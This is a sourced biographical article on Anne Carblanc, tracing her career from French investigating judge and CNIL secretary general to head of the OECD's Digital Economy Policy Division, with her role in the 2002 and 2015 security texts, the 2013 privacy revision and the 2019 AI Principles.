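# Anne Carblanc: from French magistrate to head of the OECD's Digital Economy Policy Division

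## Carblanc's legal career in France and move to the OECD

Anne Carblanc is a French jurist and former international official. In France, she worked as an investigating judge and at the Ministry of Justice, and ran the staff of the country's data protection authority in the mid-1990s. She then joined the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body where mostly wealthy democracies compare and coordinate their policies. She later became head of its Digital Economy Policy Division, whose subjects include privacy, digital security and artificial intelligence.

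The fullest account of the French years is the Datasphere Initiative's *Anne Carblanc*, an undated page from a data-governance network on whose board of trustees she sits. It covers those years in two sentences and gives no dates. One firm date comes from the annual reports of the data protection authority, the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL). The outline is as follows:

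- Ten years in the French judicial system, as an investigating judge and at the Ministry of Justice: years unknown.
- Secretary General of the CNIL: documented for 1995; start unknown; end approximate, probably 1996.
- Arrival at the OECD: date unknown, but later than the CNIL post.
- Head of the Digital Economy Policy Division: start unknown; end approximate, about 2019, since the OECD's *Audrey Plonk* has Plonk in that post from 2019 to 2023.
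- Trustee of the Datasphere Initiative: start unknown.

### What a French magistrate is

A French *magistrat* is a career member of the judicial corps, which includes both judges and public prosecutors, whereas a magistrate in English is usually a lay or junior judge who hears minor cases. Many *magistrats* enter by competitive examination and train at the École nationale de la magistrature. Lawyers call the judges the *siège*, because they sit, and the prosecutors the *parquet*. A *magistrat* can move between the two in mid-career.

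Judges and prosecutors differ most in independence. Nobody may instruct a judge on how to decide a case, and the government cannot move a judge to another post without the judge's consent. Prosecutors work in a chain of command headed by the minister of justice. At a 2020 hearing in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, a witness quoted François Molins, then the senior prosecutor at France's highest civil and criminal court, as saying that prosecutors give their superiors the chance to comment on how to handle important, financial or heavily reported cases.

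People in France have long disagreed about whether that chain of command is compatible with the rule of law. Anticor's *Etats generaux de la justice* (2021) argues for cutting it. Anticor is an anti-corruption association whose official accreditation already allows it to take a case to an investigating judge when a prosecutor does nothing. It complains that the chain of command has been an obstacle in several cases, so it is hardly neutral. But the European Court of Human Rights has held that French prosecutors are not independent enough of the executive to count as a judicial authority. Carblanc's known courtroom post was as a judge rather than a prosecutor.

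Magistrates also leave the courts for years at a time without leaving the corps. A biography of another magistrate, published by the Caisse des Dépôts, a French public financial institution, illustrates the pattern. This person judged civil and criminal cases in Saint-Nazaire from 1994 to 1997, ran offices in the Ministry of Justice until 2004, handled legal affairs and patients' rights for the Paris public hospitals until 2008, and then became a prosecutor at the Versailles court of appeal. Carblanc's path through a court, the ministry and a public authority wasn't unusual in France.

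The legal form of such a move depends on where the magistrate goes. A magistrate can take a post in the central offices of the Ministry of Justice without a secondment, because those posts belong to the judicial corps. Moving to an outside body requires a separate arrangement, such as *détachement* (secondment proper) or *mise à disposition* (a loan). Under *détachement*, the official works for the host and is paid by it, but keeps promotion and pension rights in the home corps. Under *mise à disposition*, the home employer continues to pay the official. The difference matters to a small institution's budget. According to the CNIL's *15e rapport d'activité 1994* (1995), the authority used its only new post for 1995 to convert one postal official's loan into a secondment, which added nobody to the staff. It is not known which form applied to Carblanc.

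### Investigating judge and ministry official

The Datasphere Initiative describes Carblanc's first judicial post as "a judge in charge of criminal investigations". This office, the *juge d'instruction*, has no real counterpart in English-speaking countries. In serious or complicated cases, this judge directs the investigation, rather than the police or the prosecutor. The judge looks for evidence both for and against the suspect, questions witnesses, orders searches and telephone intercepts, and decides whether the case should go to trial. Until 2001, the same judge could also order a suspect's detention before trial.

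An investigating judge has broad powers on paper but in practice depends on others to use many of them. One such judge told the Assemblée nationale, during the same parliamentary inquiry, that judges cannot carry out most of these measures alone, including intercepts, and that some cases had deserved more technical support than they got. The biography does not name the court where Carblanc sat.

Her other judicial post was "head of the criminal law department in the Ministry of Justice". French ministries have directorates, sub-directorates and offices, and "department" could translate any of them, so Carblanc may not have run the ministry's whole criminal side. An official told an Assemblée nationale inquiry that the ministry's Directorate for Criminal Affairs and Pardons drafts criminal legislation and regulations, conducts European and international negotiations on criminal matters, prepares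 the government's general instructions on prosecution policy, and operates the treaties under which states help one another with evidence and suspects. At the time of the inquiry, it employed 370 people, more than 60 of them magistrates.

Those figures date from decades after Carblanc's time, so they don't show what her own duties were. They are consistent with the biography's claim that she drafted laws and regulations on criminal procedure, which is ordinary work for a magistrate at the ministry in France. Drafting is a different skill from judging, because the drafter writes a text that ministers and parliament will then alter and adopt as their own.

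### Secretary General of the CNIL

The organisation chart in the CNIL's *16e rapport d'activité 1995* (1996) lists "Secrétaire Général : Anne CARBLANC, magistrat". This is the source closest to the event, and the later biography gives the same title. The word *magistrat* suggests that Carblanc still belonged to the judicial corps while working at the CNIL.

France had set up the CNIL under a law of 6 January 1978, which required anyone starting a computer file on named people to consult or notify it first. A ministry or other public body had to ask for its opinion. The government could override an unfavourable opinion only with the assent of the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, and by 1995 no government had tried. A private company had to file a declaration and wait for a receipt, which the CNIL could refuse to issue.

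Seventeen commissioners, among them senior judges, members of parliament and a barrister, took these decisions under the presidency of Jacques Fauvet. The secretary general worked under them with a staff of 58. In 1995 the commission received 58,903 files, 52 per cent more than the year before, or about a thousand for each member of staff, though four in five were simplified declarations that needed little study. It also received 1,636 complaints. That year it disposed of 2,643 requests for an opinion, of which 2,327 were approved automatically because the deadline passed without a response. It gave an unfavourable opinion on thirteen requests, ten of which came from student insurance funds that wanted to process lists of final-year school pupils together with their national identification numbers.

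The commissioners, not Carblanc, formally adopted these opinions, each after a report from the commissioner responsible for the sector. A later decree on the CNIL, no. 2005-1309, as reproduced by the Ministère de la Défense, lets the secretary general sign on the president's behalf for recruitment, pay, the budget and contracts. It postdates Carblanc's time there, so it can only be a rough guide to her powers. Beyond any formal powers, though, the person who organises the staff of such an office has considerable influence over which files are examined closely and which are tacitly approved.

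The Internet was becoming part of the authority's work in the same year. At a conference of European data protection commissioners in Lisbon in April 1995, the CNIL prompted the creation of an observatory to monitor how open networks would affect personal data, and took on its permanent secretariat. The authority also split its computing department in two so that one half could concentrate on telecommunications, new technologies and developments abroad. In October the European Union adopted its first general directive on data protection. These subjects are close to what Carblanc later worked on at the OECD, but there is little evidence that they led to her move. The 1995 report lists a commissioner, Louise Cadoux, as responsible for the draft directive, new technologies and the related international working groups, and doesn't describe the secretary general's part in them.

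Carblanc had left the post by the time of the following report, the CNIL's *17e rapport d'activité 1996* (1997). That report describes a major reorganisation during 1996, which changed the post by putting a secretary general for legal affairs in charge of the lawyers and leaving administration, finance and communication to a deputy. Joël Boyer, another magistrate, took the legal post. Neither report dates its organisation chart, but their forewords are dated May 1996 and May 1997, so Carblanc most likely left in 1996, and no later than spring 1997. Neither report connects her departure with the reorganisation.

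### Joining the OECD

The Datasphere Initiative places the CNIL post "prior to joining the OECD", which fits either a direct move in 1996 or 1997 or a gap between the two jobs. The biography mentions her ten years in the judicial system after it mentions the CNIL, and gives no dates for them, so a return to the courts or the ministry before the OECD is possible, if not very likely. If all ten years came before the CNIL, Carblanc was in the judicial system by about 1985. Her first post at the OECD is unknown. The biography gives no reason for the move, and the overlap in subject matter between her CNIL and OECD work does not establish one.

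Carblanc was not the only person to move from the CNIL to the OECD. Laurent Bernat, who had been in charge of information and communications at the CNIL, joined the OECD in 2003 and worked on digital security there, according to the OECD's *Bio-Book* (2018), a set of speaker biographies for a conference on that subject.

Carblanc's move to the OECD also changed the legal force of the texts she worked with. In France, an unfavourable opinion from the CNIL could stop a ministry's database. The OECD's usual instrument in this field, the Recommendation, is not legally binding, though governments that adopt one expect each other to follow it. The 1980 Privacy Guidelines and the 2019 AI Principles are both Recommendations.

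### How the OECD makes a Recommendation

The OECD has three layers. The Council, where every member country has a seat, is at the top. Specialised committees of government officials are below it, and their working parties do most of the detailed negotiation. Carblanc joined the third layer, the Secretariat, which is the permanent staff. The OECD's founding convention bars Secretariat staff from taking instructions from any government, so a French magistrate on the staff does not represent France.

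A Recommendation on digital security, for example, usually starts when a committee puts the subject on its programme of work. Secretariat staff research the problem, survey what countries already do and write a first draft. Delegates from ministries and regulators review the draft in the working party, often over several meetings, and the staff rewrite it between rounds to find wording that everyone can accept. For much of Carblanc's time at the OECD, the relevant group was the Working Party on Information Security and Privacy. Once the delegates agree, the text goes to the parent committee, now the Digital Policy Committee, which can amend it or propose it to the Council. The Council adopts it by mutual agreement, so a single objection stops it, though a country can abstain without blocking the others.

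No official can therefore claim a Recommendation as their own work in the way a scholar can claim an article. Staff write the first draft and most of the later ones, which gives them real influence because delegates tend to argue over the existing wording and seldom start again. But staff have no vote, and a sentence stays in only if every government can accept it.

Official biographies do not always distinguish clearly between the OECD staff who support committees and the officials who chair them. An OECD booklet credits Bernat, a policy analyst, with having "led the development" of the 2015 Recommendation on digital security risk management, which is a fair description of staff work. It also lists Katarina de Brisis, a Norwegian ministry official, as chair of the working party on security and privacy in 2018, and Jørgen Abild Andersen, a Danish ministry official, as chair of the parent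 committee from 2010 to 2017. The OECD page on Audrey Plonk is less precise and describes the head of the division as "leading" two committees and six working parties. Techritory's *Audrey Plonk*, a conference biography, describes the division head as "implementing the work program" of the two committees, which is closer to how the OECD works.

According to her own biography, Carblanc "drafted" laws and regulations, as well as non-binding texts on digital security, privacy and artificial intelligence. The verb is modest and fits an official's work, but the biography doesn't give the titles of the texts or separate what she wrote herself from what she supervised. Crediting her with a particular passage would require more specific evidence, such as a draft under her name to compare with the adopted version, or a delegate's account of who proposed the wording.

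## Work on information security, digital identity and privacy

Carblanc joined the OECD in 1997 to work on information privacy and security. The date comes from a speaker biography in CSISAC's *Towards an Inclusive, Equitable, and Accountable Digital Economy* (2016), the page for a forum of the civil society groups that advise the OECD on digital policy. She had left the CNIL in 1996 or early 1997, so she had little time to return to the courts before joining the OECD. The biography also places her in the 1981 class of the École nationale de la magistrature, so her ten judicial years could all have come before the CNIL.

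Her exact title during her first decade at the OECD is unknown. From 2009 to early 2012 she was Special Counsellor to the directors of the Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation (STI), which handles digital policy. She was responsible for strategic planning and coordination, particularly in "global relations". By October 2013 she headed a division. So she was on the security and privacy staff when the OECD wrote its 2002 security guidelines, in the directors' office when the review of the Privacy Guidelines began, and head of division when the Council adopted a new security text in 2015.

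### The paper on digital identity

In September 2006, Carblanc presented a paper, "Digital identity and its management in e-society", at a NATO research workshop in Jerusalem on automated systems for identifying people. The proceedings appeared as Mordini and Green's *Identity, security and democracy* (2009).

A digital identity is the data by which a computer system recognises someone, such as a username, a national number or a stored fingerprint. Carblanc observed that biometrics and connected systems were changing how people used their identities. Businesses and public services wanted to manage users' identities and permissions across many systems. She suggested that one of the most important tasks was to clarify which rights and obligations attach to a digital identity and its management. For example, if a bank opens an account on the strength of a faulty government identity check, it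 isn't obvious who should bear the loss.

The main source on the rest of her argument is *Identity management of e-ID, privacy and security in Europe* (2008) by Paul De Hert, a law professor in Brussels and Tilburg, who cites her paper three times. He uses its definition of identity management as the processes and tools that establish who a user is in a system, as when a company enrols an employee or a customer.

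De Hert cites her paper again for the complaint that some governments are building simple, centralised identity systems around unique identifiers and ignoring the risks. If every service uses the same number, anyone with access to two databases can match the records. This was an old worry in France. The OECD's *The Evolving Privacy Landscape* (2011) traces the law that created the CNIL to a commission appointed in 1974, after the public learned of a proposal to link government databases through personal identifiers. Carblanc had run the CNIL's staff, so she almost certainly knew that history. But De Hert wrote the sentence about governments and cited her paper in a footnote, so the sharp wording may be his.

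The remaining citation credits Carblanc with advocating a holistic approach, in which all stakeholders help develop a framework and guiding principles. This is how the OECD normally works. The argument is thin, because people who agree on who should take part can still disagree about the framework and principles themselves.

The human rights argument is De Hert's own, and none of the three citations attributes such an argument, or a view on anonymity, to Carblanc. De Hert says European data protection law gives people rights over their data but doesn't oblige anyone to build systems that put users in control. As long as customers consent, a business has no duty to look for a better design. As an example of what a better design could do, he says holders of the Belgian electronic identity card would in future be able to prove that they were over 18 without revealing anything else.

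De Hert then describes how the German Constitutional Court recognised a right to "informational self-determination" in a 1983 case about the census, meaning that people need protection from unlimited collection and use of their data if they are to develop freely. In February 2008 the court added a right to the confidentiality and integrity of information systems, and held that secret online searches of computers by government agencies violated it. The state may make exceptions only where facts point to a concrete danger to people's lives, bodies or freedom, or to the foundations of the state. A judge must approve the search, and technical safeguards must protect the core of private life.

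This is one possible answer to Carblanc's question about rights, and citizens can enforce a constitutional right in court, which they couldn't do with her guiding principles. But De Hert says only that the court "seems to pave the way" for a right to have one's digital identity protected. The ruling concerns secret searches, and doesn't settle whether a ministry may give every citizen a single number or how much information a shop may ask its customers for.

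Carblanc wrote about digital identity early by the OECD's standards. According to the OECD's *Digital Identity Management* (2011), its working party on security and privacy first explored the subject in 2007, the year after the Jerusalem workshop. The OECD also adopted a Recommendation on electronic authentication that year, and in 2009 it published a report on the role of digital identity management. There is no evidence that Carblanc's paper put the subject on the agenda. Even De Hert relies much more on another text from her directorate, a 2008 working paper by Mary Rundle and colleagues.

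### The 2002 guidelines and the "culture of security"

The OECD has rewritten its general security guidance twice since its first guidelines of 1992. Laurent Bernat, the analyst in charge of the subject, explained why on 24 October 2013 at a public session in Bali of the Internet Governance Forum, the annual United Nations meeting on Internet policy. Carblanc was also on the panel. Their remarks are recorded in rough live captions (Internet Governance Forum, 2013).

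Bernat said that in 1992 most computer systems were closed, and connecting them cost money. An organisation could keep intruders out by keeping its system closed, and could leave security to one person. By 2002 the Internet had made systems open by default, and the economic benefits came from that openness. Nobody could make an open system completely secure, so the practical aim became to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and everyone who used the network shared some of the responsibility.

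The OECD Council adopted the new *Guidelines for the Security of Information Systems and Networks* on 25 July 2002. They apply to "participants", a term covering governments, businesses, other organisations and individual users. The nine principles are awareness, responsibility, response, ethics, democracy, risk assessment, security design and implementation, security management, and reassessment. Under the democracy principle, security measures should be compatible with the free flow of information, confidential communication and the protection of personal data. The United Nations General Assembly later based a resolution on the guidelines.

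Carblanc told the Bali audience that she had worked on the 2002 guidelines and on later OECD guidance about protecting critical information infrastructure, the systems whose failure would seriously damage a country. She didn't describe her tasks. According to OECD biographies, another official, Audrey Plonk, led the infrastructure work before leaving for Intel in 2008. The chairman in Bali said that Plonk had been helping Carblanc.

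A member of the audience from UNESCO asked what a "culture of security" was. Carblanc answered that citizens, employees and officials should all come to think of security as routine. She recalled an example used at the time, airline passengers switching off their phones, to explain that users form a chain in which one careless person can endanger the others. She believed the phrase was Australian, but added that "there's a dispute going on" about its origin. The business representative on the panel remembered a different example, looking both ways before crossing the street. He also remembered that some people in 2002 were uncomfortable because the phrase might suggest Big Brother.

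The guidelines had less effect than their drafters wanted. Plonk, by then on the panel for Intel, said the guidelines had influenced government policy less than the Privacy Guidelines had, because officials found them harder to translate into decisions. Bernat conceded that many people had never understood the change of approach in 2002. He partly blamed the word "security", because it suggests that a system is either secure or insecure, when there is always some risk, and because some readers took it to mean national security.

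### The 2015 Recommendation on digital security risk

On 17 September 2015 the Council replaced the guidelines with the Recommendation on Digital Security Risk Management for Economic and Social Prosperity. Bernat had described the thinking behind it two years earlier in Bali: "security's not the goal. Management of the risk is the goal".

The 2002 guidelines already called for risk assessments and referred to an acceptable level of risk, and Bernat said that the revision was not meant to change the paradigm again. The main difference is what an organisation tries to protect. Risk assessment in the 2002 text concerns potential harm to information systems and networks, while the newer approach focuses on risk to the economic and social activities that depend on them.

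A firm that sells spare parts for farm machinery might want to link its ordering system to its suppliers' computers. Under the 2002 guidelines, its IT manager would check that the systems were up to date and look for weaknesses, including any that could spread to or from a supplier. The manager would choose safeguards in proportion to the value of the information on the system, agree with the suppliers to share warnings of attacks, avoid intrusive monitoring of staff, and repeat this process regularly.

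Under the 2015 approach, the firm's directors would start with the business. If the link saved €300,000 a year, and an attack stopped orders for four days about once every five years at €60,000 a day, the average loss would be €48,000 a year and the link would be worth having. A telephone ordering service that halved the loss for €15,000 a year would also be worth having. A complete duplicate of the system would be safer, but at €90,000 a year it would cost more than it saved. A manager who thought only about the system might have bought the duplicate or refused the link.

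The example also shows a weakness in the economic approach. The firm can put a price on its own lost orders, but it has less reason to count what its customers lose if someone steals their data. The 2002 guidelines addressed this problem by stating that participants should consider harm to others. In Bali, Bernat said the revision would also have to ensure that security policies respected fundamental values.

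The session took place a few months after revelations about the scale of state surveillance on the Internet, and Plonk said the experts working on the revision kept struggling to separate economic security from national security. The OECD's mandate is largely economic, which gave it an institutional reason, in addition to an intellectual one, to prefer the economic framing.

The 1992 guidelines included a section on what governments should do. The 2002 text dropped it, but the revision gave governments more attention. Bernat had expected this because many countries had by then written national cybersecurity strategies that the OECD could compare. An OECD report covered in GovInsider's *OECD* called for every country to have such a strategy, with support from the highest level of government, and warned that nobody could eliminate digital risk and still get the economic benefits.

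Runnegar (2015), in *OECD's New Approach For Digital Security Is A Major Milestone*, welcomed the Recommendation on behalf of the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open Internet. She noted that it matched the society's own security principles well, so the praise came from an organization that already held similar views. The OECD working party that now handles digital security still concentrates on risks to economic and social activities.

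Carblanc's documented role in the 2015 text was managerial. Bernat, who led its development, worked in her division, and in Bali she left it to him to describe the revision.

### The revision of the Privacy Guidelines

The 1980 Privacy Guidelines aimed to protect people from the misuse of their data and to stop national privacy laws from needlessly blocking the flow of data between countries. Under their eight basic principles, an organisation should limit the data it collects, keep it relevant and accurate, and state its purpose no later than the time of collection. It should use the data only for that purpose or a compatible one, unless the person consents or the law allows otherwise. It should also keep the data safe, be open about its practices, let people see and challenge what it holds on them, and be accountable for following the principles.

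Ministers meeting in Seoul in 2008 called for an assessment of the OECD's privacy guidelines, and the OECD prepared for it with a series of events around the guidelines' 30th anniversary in 2010. A notice for one event that year lists Michael Donohue as presenting the review for the Secretariat. Barbara Bucknell, from the office of Canada's privacy commissioner, helped prepare the report that followed in 2011.

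According to *The OECD Privacy Framework* (OECD, 2013), the Working Party on Information Security and Privacy later agreed on terms of reference that described a "profound change of scale" in the role of personal data since 1980. Organisations collected far more of it, could infer more from it, and moved it continuously around the world. The working party convened a group of experts from government, business, universities, civil society and the technical community. Jennifer Stoddart, Canada's privacy commissioner, chaired the group, and Omer Tene, a consultant, was its rapporteur. The Council adopted the resulting changes on 11 July 2013.

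The eight principles stayed as they were. So did the scope, which covers both public and private bodies, and the key definitions. The main additions were:

- Privacy management programmes, which organisations should base on an assessment of the risks to people's privacy and be ready to show to a regulator.
- Notice of data breaches, to the authorities when a breach is significant and to the people affected when it is likely to harm them.
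- National privacy strategies, coordinated at the highest levels of government.
- A call for each country to establish an authority to enforce its privacy laws.

The Council also rewrote the rules on sending data abroad. An organisation remains accountable for the data it controls, wherever they are. A country should not restrict transfers if the receiving country substantially observes the guidelines or if there are sufficient safeguards. Carblanc explained in Bali that, under these rules, data should flow freely to an organisation in a country with no privacy law if that organisation provides equivalent protection. She acknowledged that the European Union required more.

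Of the changes, Carblanc singled out the call for national strategies, which she said was "not something which is trivial" because governments had long treated privacy as a human right, a consumer right or a technical matter for experts. She thought privacy now needed objectives set at the top of government, coordination between ministries and consultation with everyone concerned. This is one of the few policy opinions on record in her own name.

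Her part in running the review is less clear. In Bali, Plonk commended "Anne and her team" for an inclusive process that had taken several years. Plonk was a former colleague on the same panel, but had followed the revision from outside the Secretariat and knew how it had gone. But Carblanc was Special Counsellor to the directors until early 2012, after the anniversary events and the terms of reference. She may have supervised the review from that post, or taken it over when she moved to the division.

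The main criticism of the revision is that the Council kept the definition of a "data controller" and the principles that rely on a person's knowledge or consent, although the OECD's own preparatory work had raised doubts about both. In a 2011 report, two years before the revision, the OECD found that people increasingly struggled to understand how organisations used their data, and that privacy notices gave them too little information or too much. It also questioned whether the idea of a data controller, the party that decides what happens to the data, could cover everyone involved in modern services.

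Plonk replied that the principles were solid enough to remain relevant, and that the new emphasis on accountability moved some of the burden from users to businesses. The business representative added that consent means the same thing on a computer, a watch or an electronic tag but has to work differently on each. He or she said a new explanatory memorandum dealt with such questions. Both speakers had taken part in the revision, so they were to some extent defending their own work.

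Their reply is convincing on consent, since an organisation should run a privacy programme for all the personal data it controls, whether or not anyone reads its notices. It is less convincing on controllers, because when an app maker, an advertising network and a phone manufacturer all influence what happens to the same data, a duty on "the controller" doesn't help much until someone works out which of them is the controller.

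Carblanc didn't present the revision as a complete overhaul, and said more work might be needed. When the chairman asked the panel to name the biggest challenge of the next few years, she agreed with Plonk that it was trust. As an example, she said that analysing very large sets of personal data could help prevent Alzheimer's disease but raised privacy concerns that would be difficult, and "absolutely necessary", to address.

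## Head of the Digital Economy Policy Division, the AI Principles and departure

Carblanc became a head of division on an unknown date between early 2012, when her post in the directors' office ended, and October 2013. She appears as "Head of OECD Division on Digital Economy Policy" in the OECD's *Summary of the CDEP Technology Foresight Forum* (2017), which covers a November 2016 meeting.

The division provided the staff for two committees of government officials, the Committee on Digital Economy Policy (CDEP) and the Committee for Consumer Policy, according to an OECD biography of Carblanc's successor, Plonk. The work ranged from telecommunications networks and digital statistics to privacy, security and consumer protection, so AI was at first a small addition.

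In June 2016 the OECD held a ministerial meeting on the digital economy in Cancún, Mexico, its first since Seoul in 2008. Ministers signed a declaration that supported the free flow of information and an open Internet, and promised work on digital security and skills. CDEP was the committee responsible, so Carblanc's division almost certainly did much of the preparation. But the only record of her own part is a speaker biography for the civil society forum held alongside the meeting.

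### How AI reached the committee

Every two years CDEP held a half-day forum on a new technology, covering big data in 2012 and the Internet of things in 2014. The OECD's *Technology Foresight Forum 2016* (2016) reports that the member countries chose AI for 2016, with strong support from Japan's communications ministry. Jerry Sheehan, who later directed the OECD's science and technology directorate, also told Japan Spotlight that the work began with "a good push from Japan".

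Japan already had a text in mind, a proposal it had made to the G7 in April 2016. Susumu Hirano, a professor at Chuo University, told the forum about it on 17 November that year. The proposal contained eight draft principles for AI developers: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. Japan had modelled them on the OECD's own Privacy Guidelines.

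Several participants urged the OECD to write general guidelines on AI, and some thought governments might have to prohibit certain uses, such as autonomous weapons. Others doubted that "ethics by design" could work across borders, because ethics and the laws that codify it are often national. The organisers had chosen to focus on "applied AI", systems built for a particular task, and treated machines with general intelligence as a more distant possibility.

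Closing the forum, Carblanc said people were only beginning to understand the effects of AI on employment and redistribution, security, privacy, responsibility, transparency and training, and that there was a consensus on the need for "a human-centric AI". She then set out a timetable of analysis in 2017, a discussion with all interested groups that September, and guidance or a draft Recommendation in 2018 if the committee's members agreed.

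The work roughly kept to this timetable. The discussion took place in October 2017, a month late, and drafting began in 2018 but ran into the following year. Carblanc's remarks are the clearest evidence of her part in the AI Principles, because in them she proposed a Recommendation two and a half years before the Council adopted one. But she was summing up a discussion in which several speakers had already asked for guidelines, so the idea may not have been hers.

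Carblanc spoke about AI again on 6 June 2017, at the OECD's annual public forum in Paris. The OECD (2017) programme lists her as an opening speaker in a three-hour session, with a McKinsey partner, the founder of a French AI company, and officials from Italy and Denmark. Unsigned notes of the session, *Me, Myself and A.I*, summarise her talk in one line, which names employment, legal liability and bias as challenges. The line doesn't mention privacy, which is odd for a former secretary general of the CNIL, but such a short summary is weak evidence that she left it out.

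### The 2017 conference and a misattributed speech

The conference "AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies" was held in Paris on 26 and 27 October 2017. Officials from labour ministries, data protection and consumer authorities, and science and space agencies attended, though they rarely met on the same subject. According to the summary in the OECD's *AI*, participants broadly agreed that AI was developing so quickly that national and international policy frameworks were needed.

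That December the OECD and the Japanese ministry ran a workshop of the same name at the Internet Governance Forum in Geneva. An OECD speaker at the workshop described the conference and said it might be followed by a "very high level, non-binding framework" to give governments a checklist of things to consider when making AI policy. Digital Watch's *AI* (2017) credits the OECD presentation to Carblanc, and it would be a valuable statement of her views if she had given it.

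Carblanc almost certainly didn't give the OECD presentation at the Internet Governance Forum's session on AI. The organisers' report, the Internet Governance Forum's *AI* (2017), names the presenter as Karine Perset, an economist in Carblanc's division. So does the journalist Saez (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence Holds Enticing Promise, Needs Framework, Say OECD, Microsoft, IEEE*. The live captions in the Internet Governance Forum's *WS93 AI* (2017) add to the confusion by attributing the speech to a Microsoft employee. The mistake probably comes from the advance plan, the Internet Governance Forum's *WS #93 AI* (2017), which gave Carblanc five minutes for closing remarks, though the organisers' report doesn't list her among the speakers.

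### The expert group and the draft

In May 2018 CDEP agreed to form a group of experts to work out what AI principles should cover, aiming for a draft Recommendation in 2019. The group, known as AIGO, met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, according to the OECD background note to the Recommendation. Its chair was Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister who also chaired CDEP. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology hosted one meeting and the AI ministry of the United Arab Emirates hosted another.

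The OECD's list of participants has 55 members, 33 of whom came through national delegations or the European Commission, though some were academics whom a government had nominated. Hirano was one of these academics, so a promoter of the Japanese draft also helped set the scope of the OECD's text. Business had four seats, trade unions two, the OECD's civil society council two and the technical community one. The other 13 members were invited experts, including Jack Clark of OpenAI and Verity Harding of DeepMind. Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates took part although none was an OECD member.

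AIGO had subgroups on what an AI system is and what stages it goes through from design to operation, two questions that any later text would depend on. The group's final paper, published by the OECD, offers a common understanding of both. The stages matter because different people control different stages. A company that trains a model may know little about how a hospital later uses it, and the hospital may know little about the training data.

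AIGO could only advise. CDEP's delegates turned its output into a draft Recommendation, consulted other OECD committees, and approved the text at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019, about a month after AIGO's last meeting. Staff in Carblanc's division most likely prepared the successive drafts, as the Secretariat normally does, but the list of participants includes no OECD staff, so it can't show who did what.

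*Artificial Intelligence in Society*, a companion book, lists three members of the division, Perset, Nishigata and Aranda, as core authors and credits Perset with the overall editing and coordination. Carblanc, as head of division, "provided leadership and oversight" together with the director and deputy director of the directorate. The book is separate from the Recommendation, but the same committee commissioned both, and the work was probably divided in a similar way. The record of the 2016 forum also lists Perset as the first contact and Carblanc as the second. On this evidence, Perset ran the AI work from day to day and Carblanc supervised it.

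### What the AI Principles contain

The Council adopted the Recommendation at ministerial level on 22 May 2019. All 36 members accepted it, as did Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The preamble to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) cites the Privacy Guidelines and the 2015 Recommendation on digital security risk, two of the texts Carblanc's division looked after.

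The first half is for "AI actors", the organisations and people who develop, deploy or operate AI systems. It has five principles:

- **Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.** AI should benefit people and the planet, and reduce inequality.
- **Human-centred values and fairness.** AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, with safeguards such as a capacity for human determination.
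- **Transparency and explainability.** People should know when they are dealing with AI, and be able to understand and challenge results that harm them.
- **Robustness, security and safety.** Systems should work properly under normal use and foreseeable misuse, and AI actors should keep records and manage risks at every stage.
- **Accountability.** AI actors should answer for the proper functioning of their systems, according to their roles.

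The second half has five recommendations to governments:

- Invest in AI research and development, including open datasets.
- Foster the digital infrastructure that AI needs, and ways to share data safely.
- Shape policies that help AI move from research into use, for example through controlled experiments.
- Build people's skills and prepare for changes in the labour market, with support for workers whose jobs disappear.
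- Cooperate internationally on standards, shared knowledge and comparable measurements.

A bank that uses an AI system to screen loan applications should, under the principles, tell applicants so, check the system for discrimination, and keep enough records to trace a decision back to its data. Rejected applicants should get a plain account of the factors and logic behind the refusal, and a way to contest it. But the information only has to be "appropriate to the context" and consistent with the state of the art. If the bank replies that nobody can yet explain how its model reaches a result, the Recommendation doesn't settle whether the bank may keep using it.

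The text deals unevenly with the three challenges Carblanc named in 2017. It covers employment in a separate recommendation and bias under fairness. It addresses legal liability only through the general principle of accountability, which does not specify who should compensate the applicant if the bank blames its supplier.

At their Osaka summit in June 2019, G20 leaders welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the Recommendation, according to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. The G20 includes China, India and Russia, so governments with very different political systems now supported language that the OECD's members had negotiated.

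### Rotenberg's demands and the case for broad principles

Marc Rotenberg, then executive director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a Washington campaign group, held one of the two civil society seats on AIGO. In November 2018 he asked the OECD for firmer commitments, including a ban on governments giving citizens a single all-purpose score and a duty to shut down any AI system that people could no longer control. Both appear in the Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence, which a coalition linked to his organisation had launched in Brussels the month before.

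The OECD adopted neither. The Recommendation doesn't mention scoring schemes. Such a scheme might well breach the passages on dignity, autonomy and non-discrimination, but a government that wanted one could argue that its version respected all three. On control, the 2019 text included only the "capacity for human determination", as an example of a safeguard that AI actors should use where it suits the context.

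Civil society did better on explanations. The Universal Guidelines claim a right to know "the factors, the logic, and the techniques" behind an AI decision. The Recommendation refers to the factors and the logic but not the techniques. Both texts also use the unusual phrase "human determination". Rotenberg may well have brought this wording with him, but European data protection law already used similar language about the logic of automated decisions, so other members could have suggested it.

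One practical argument for broad principles is that the Council decides by mutual agreement, and a list of prohibitions gives each government something to object to. Broad wording also made it easier for the G20 to take up the text. Many opponents of government scoring had China's social credit programmes in mind, and China would have been unlikely to welcome a text that condemned them. China's support was a success if the principles were meant to create a common vocabulary, but it is much less impressive if they were meant to restrain governments.

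Defenders can also argue that binding law may follow. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses a definition of AI very close to the OECD's and prohibits some forms of social scoring. This is a good argument for agreeing on definitions early, because legislatures can easily adopt them. It is a weaker reason to leave out prohibitions, since the Union reached its ban without the OECD's help. Still, a ban in a Recommendation would have been non-binding, like the rest of the text. It would have given Rotenberg a clear standard for criticising governments, but he could not have enforced it in court.

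### Departure in 2019

Carblanc left the post in 2019, most likely after the adoption of the AI Principles. Plonk took over the same year, but the European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile* of her doesn't give the month. An OECD speaker list shows that Plonk was still at Intel in mid-December 2018. The acknowledgements in the companion book on AI, published in June 2019, name Carblanc as head of division, not as a former head. They may describe her position while the book was being prepared, so they don't quite prove that Carblanc was still in office on 22 May.

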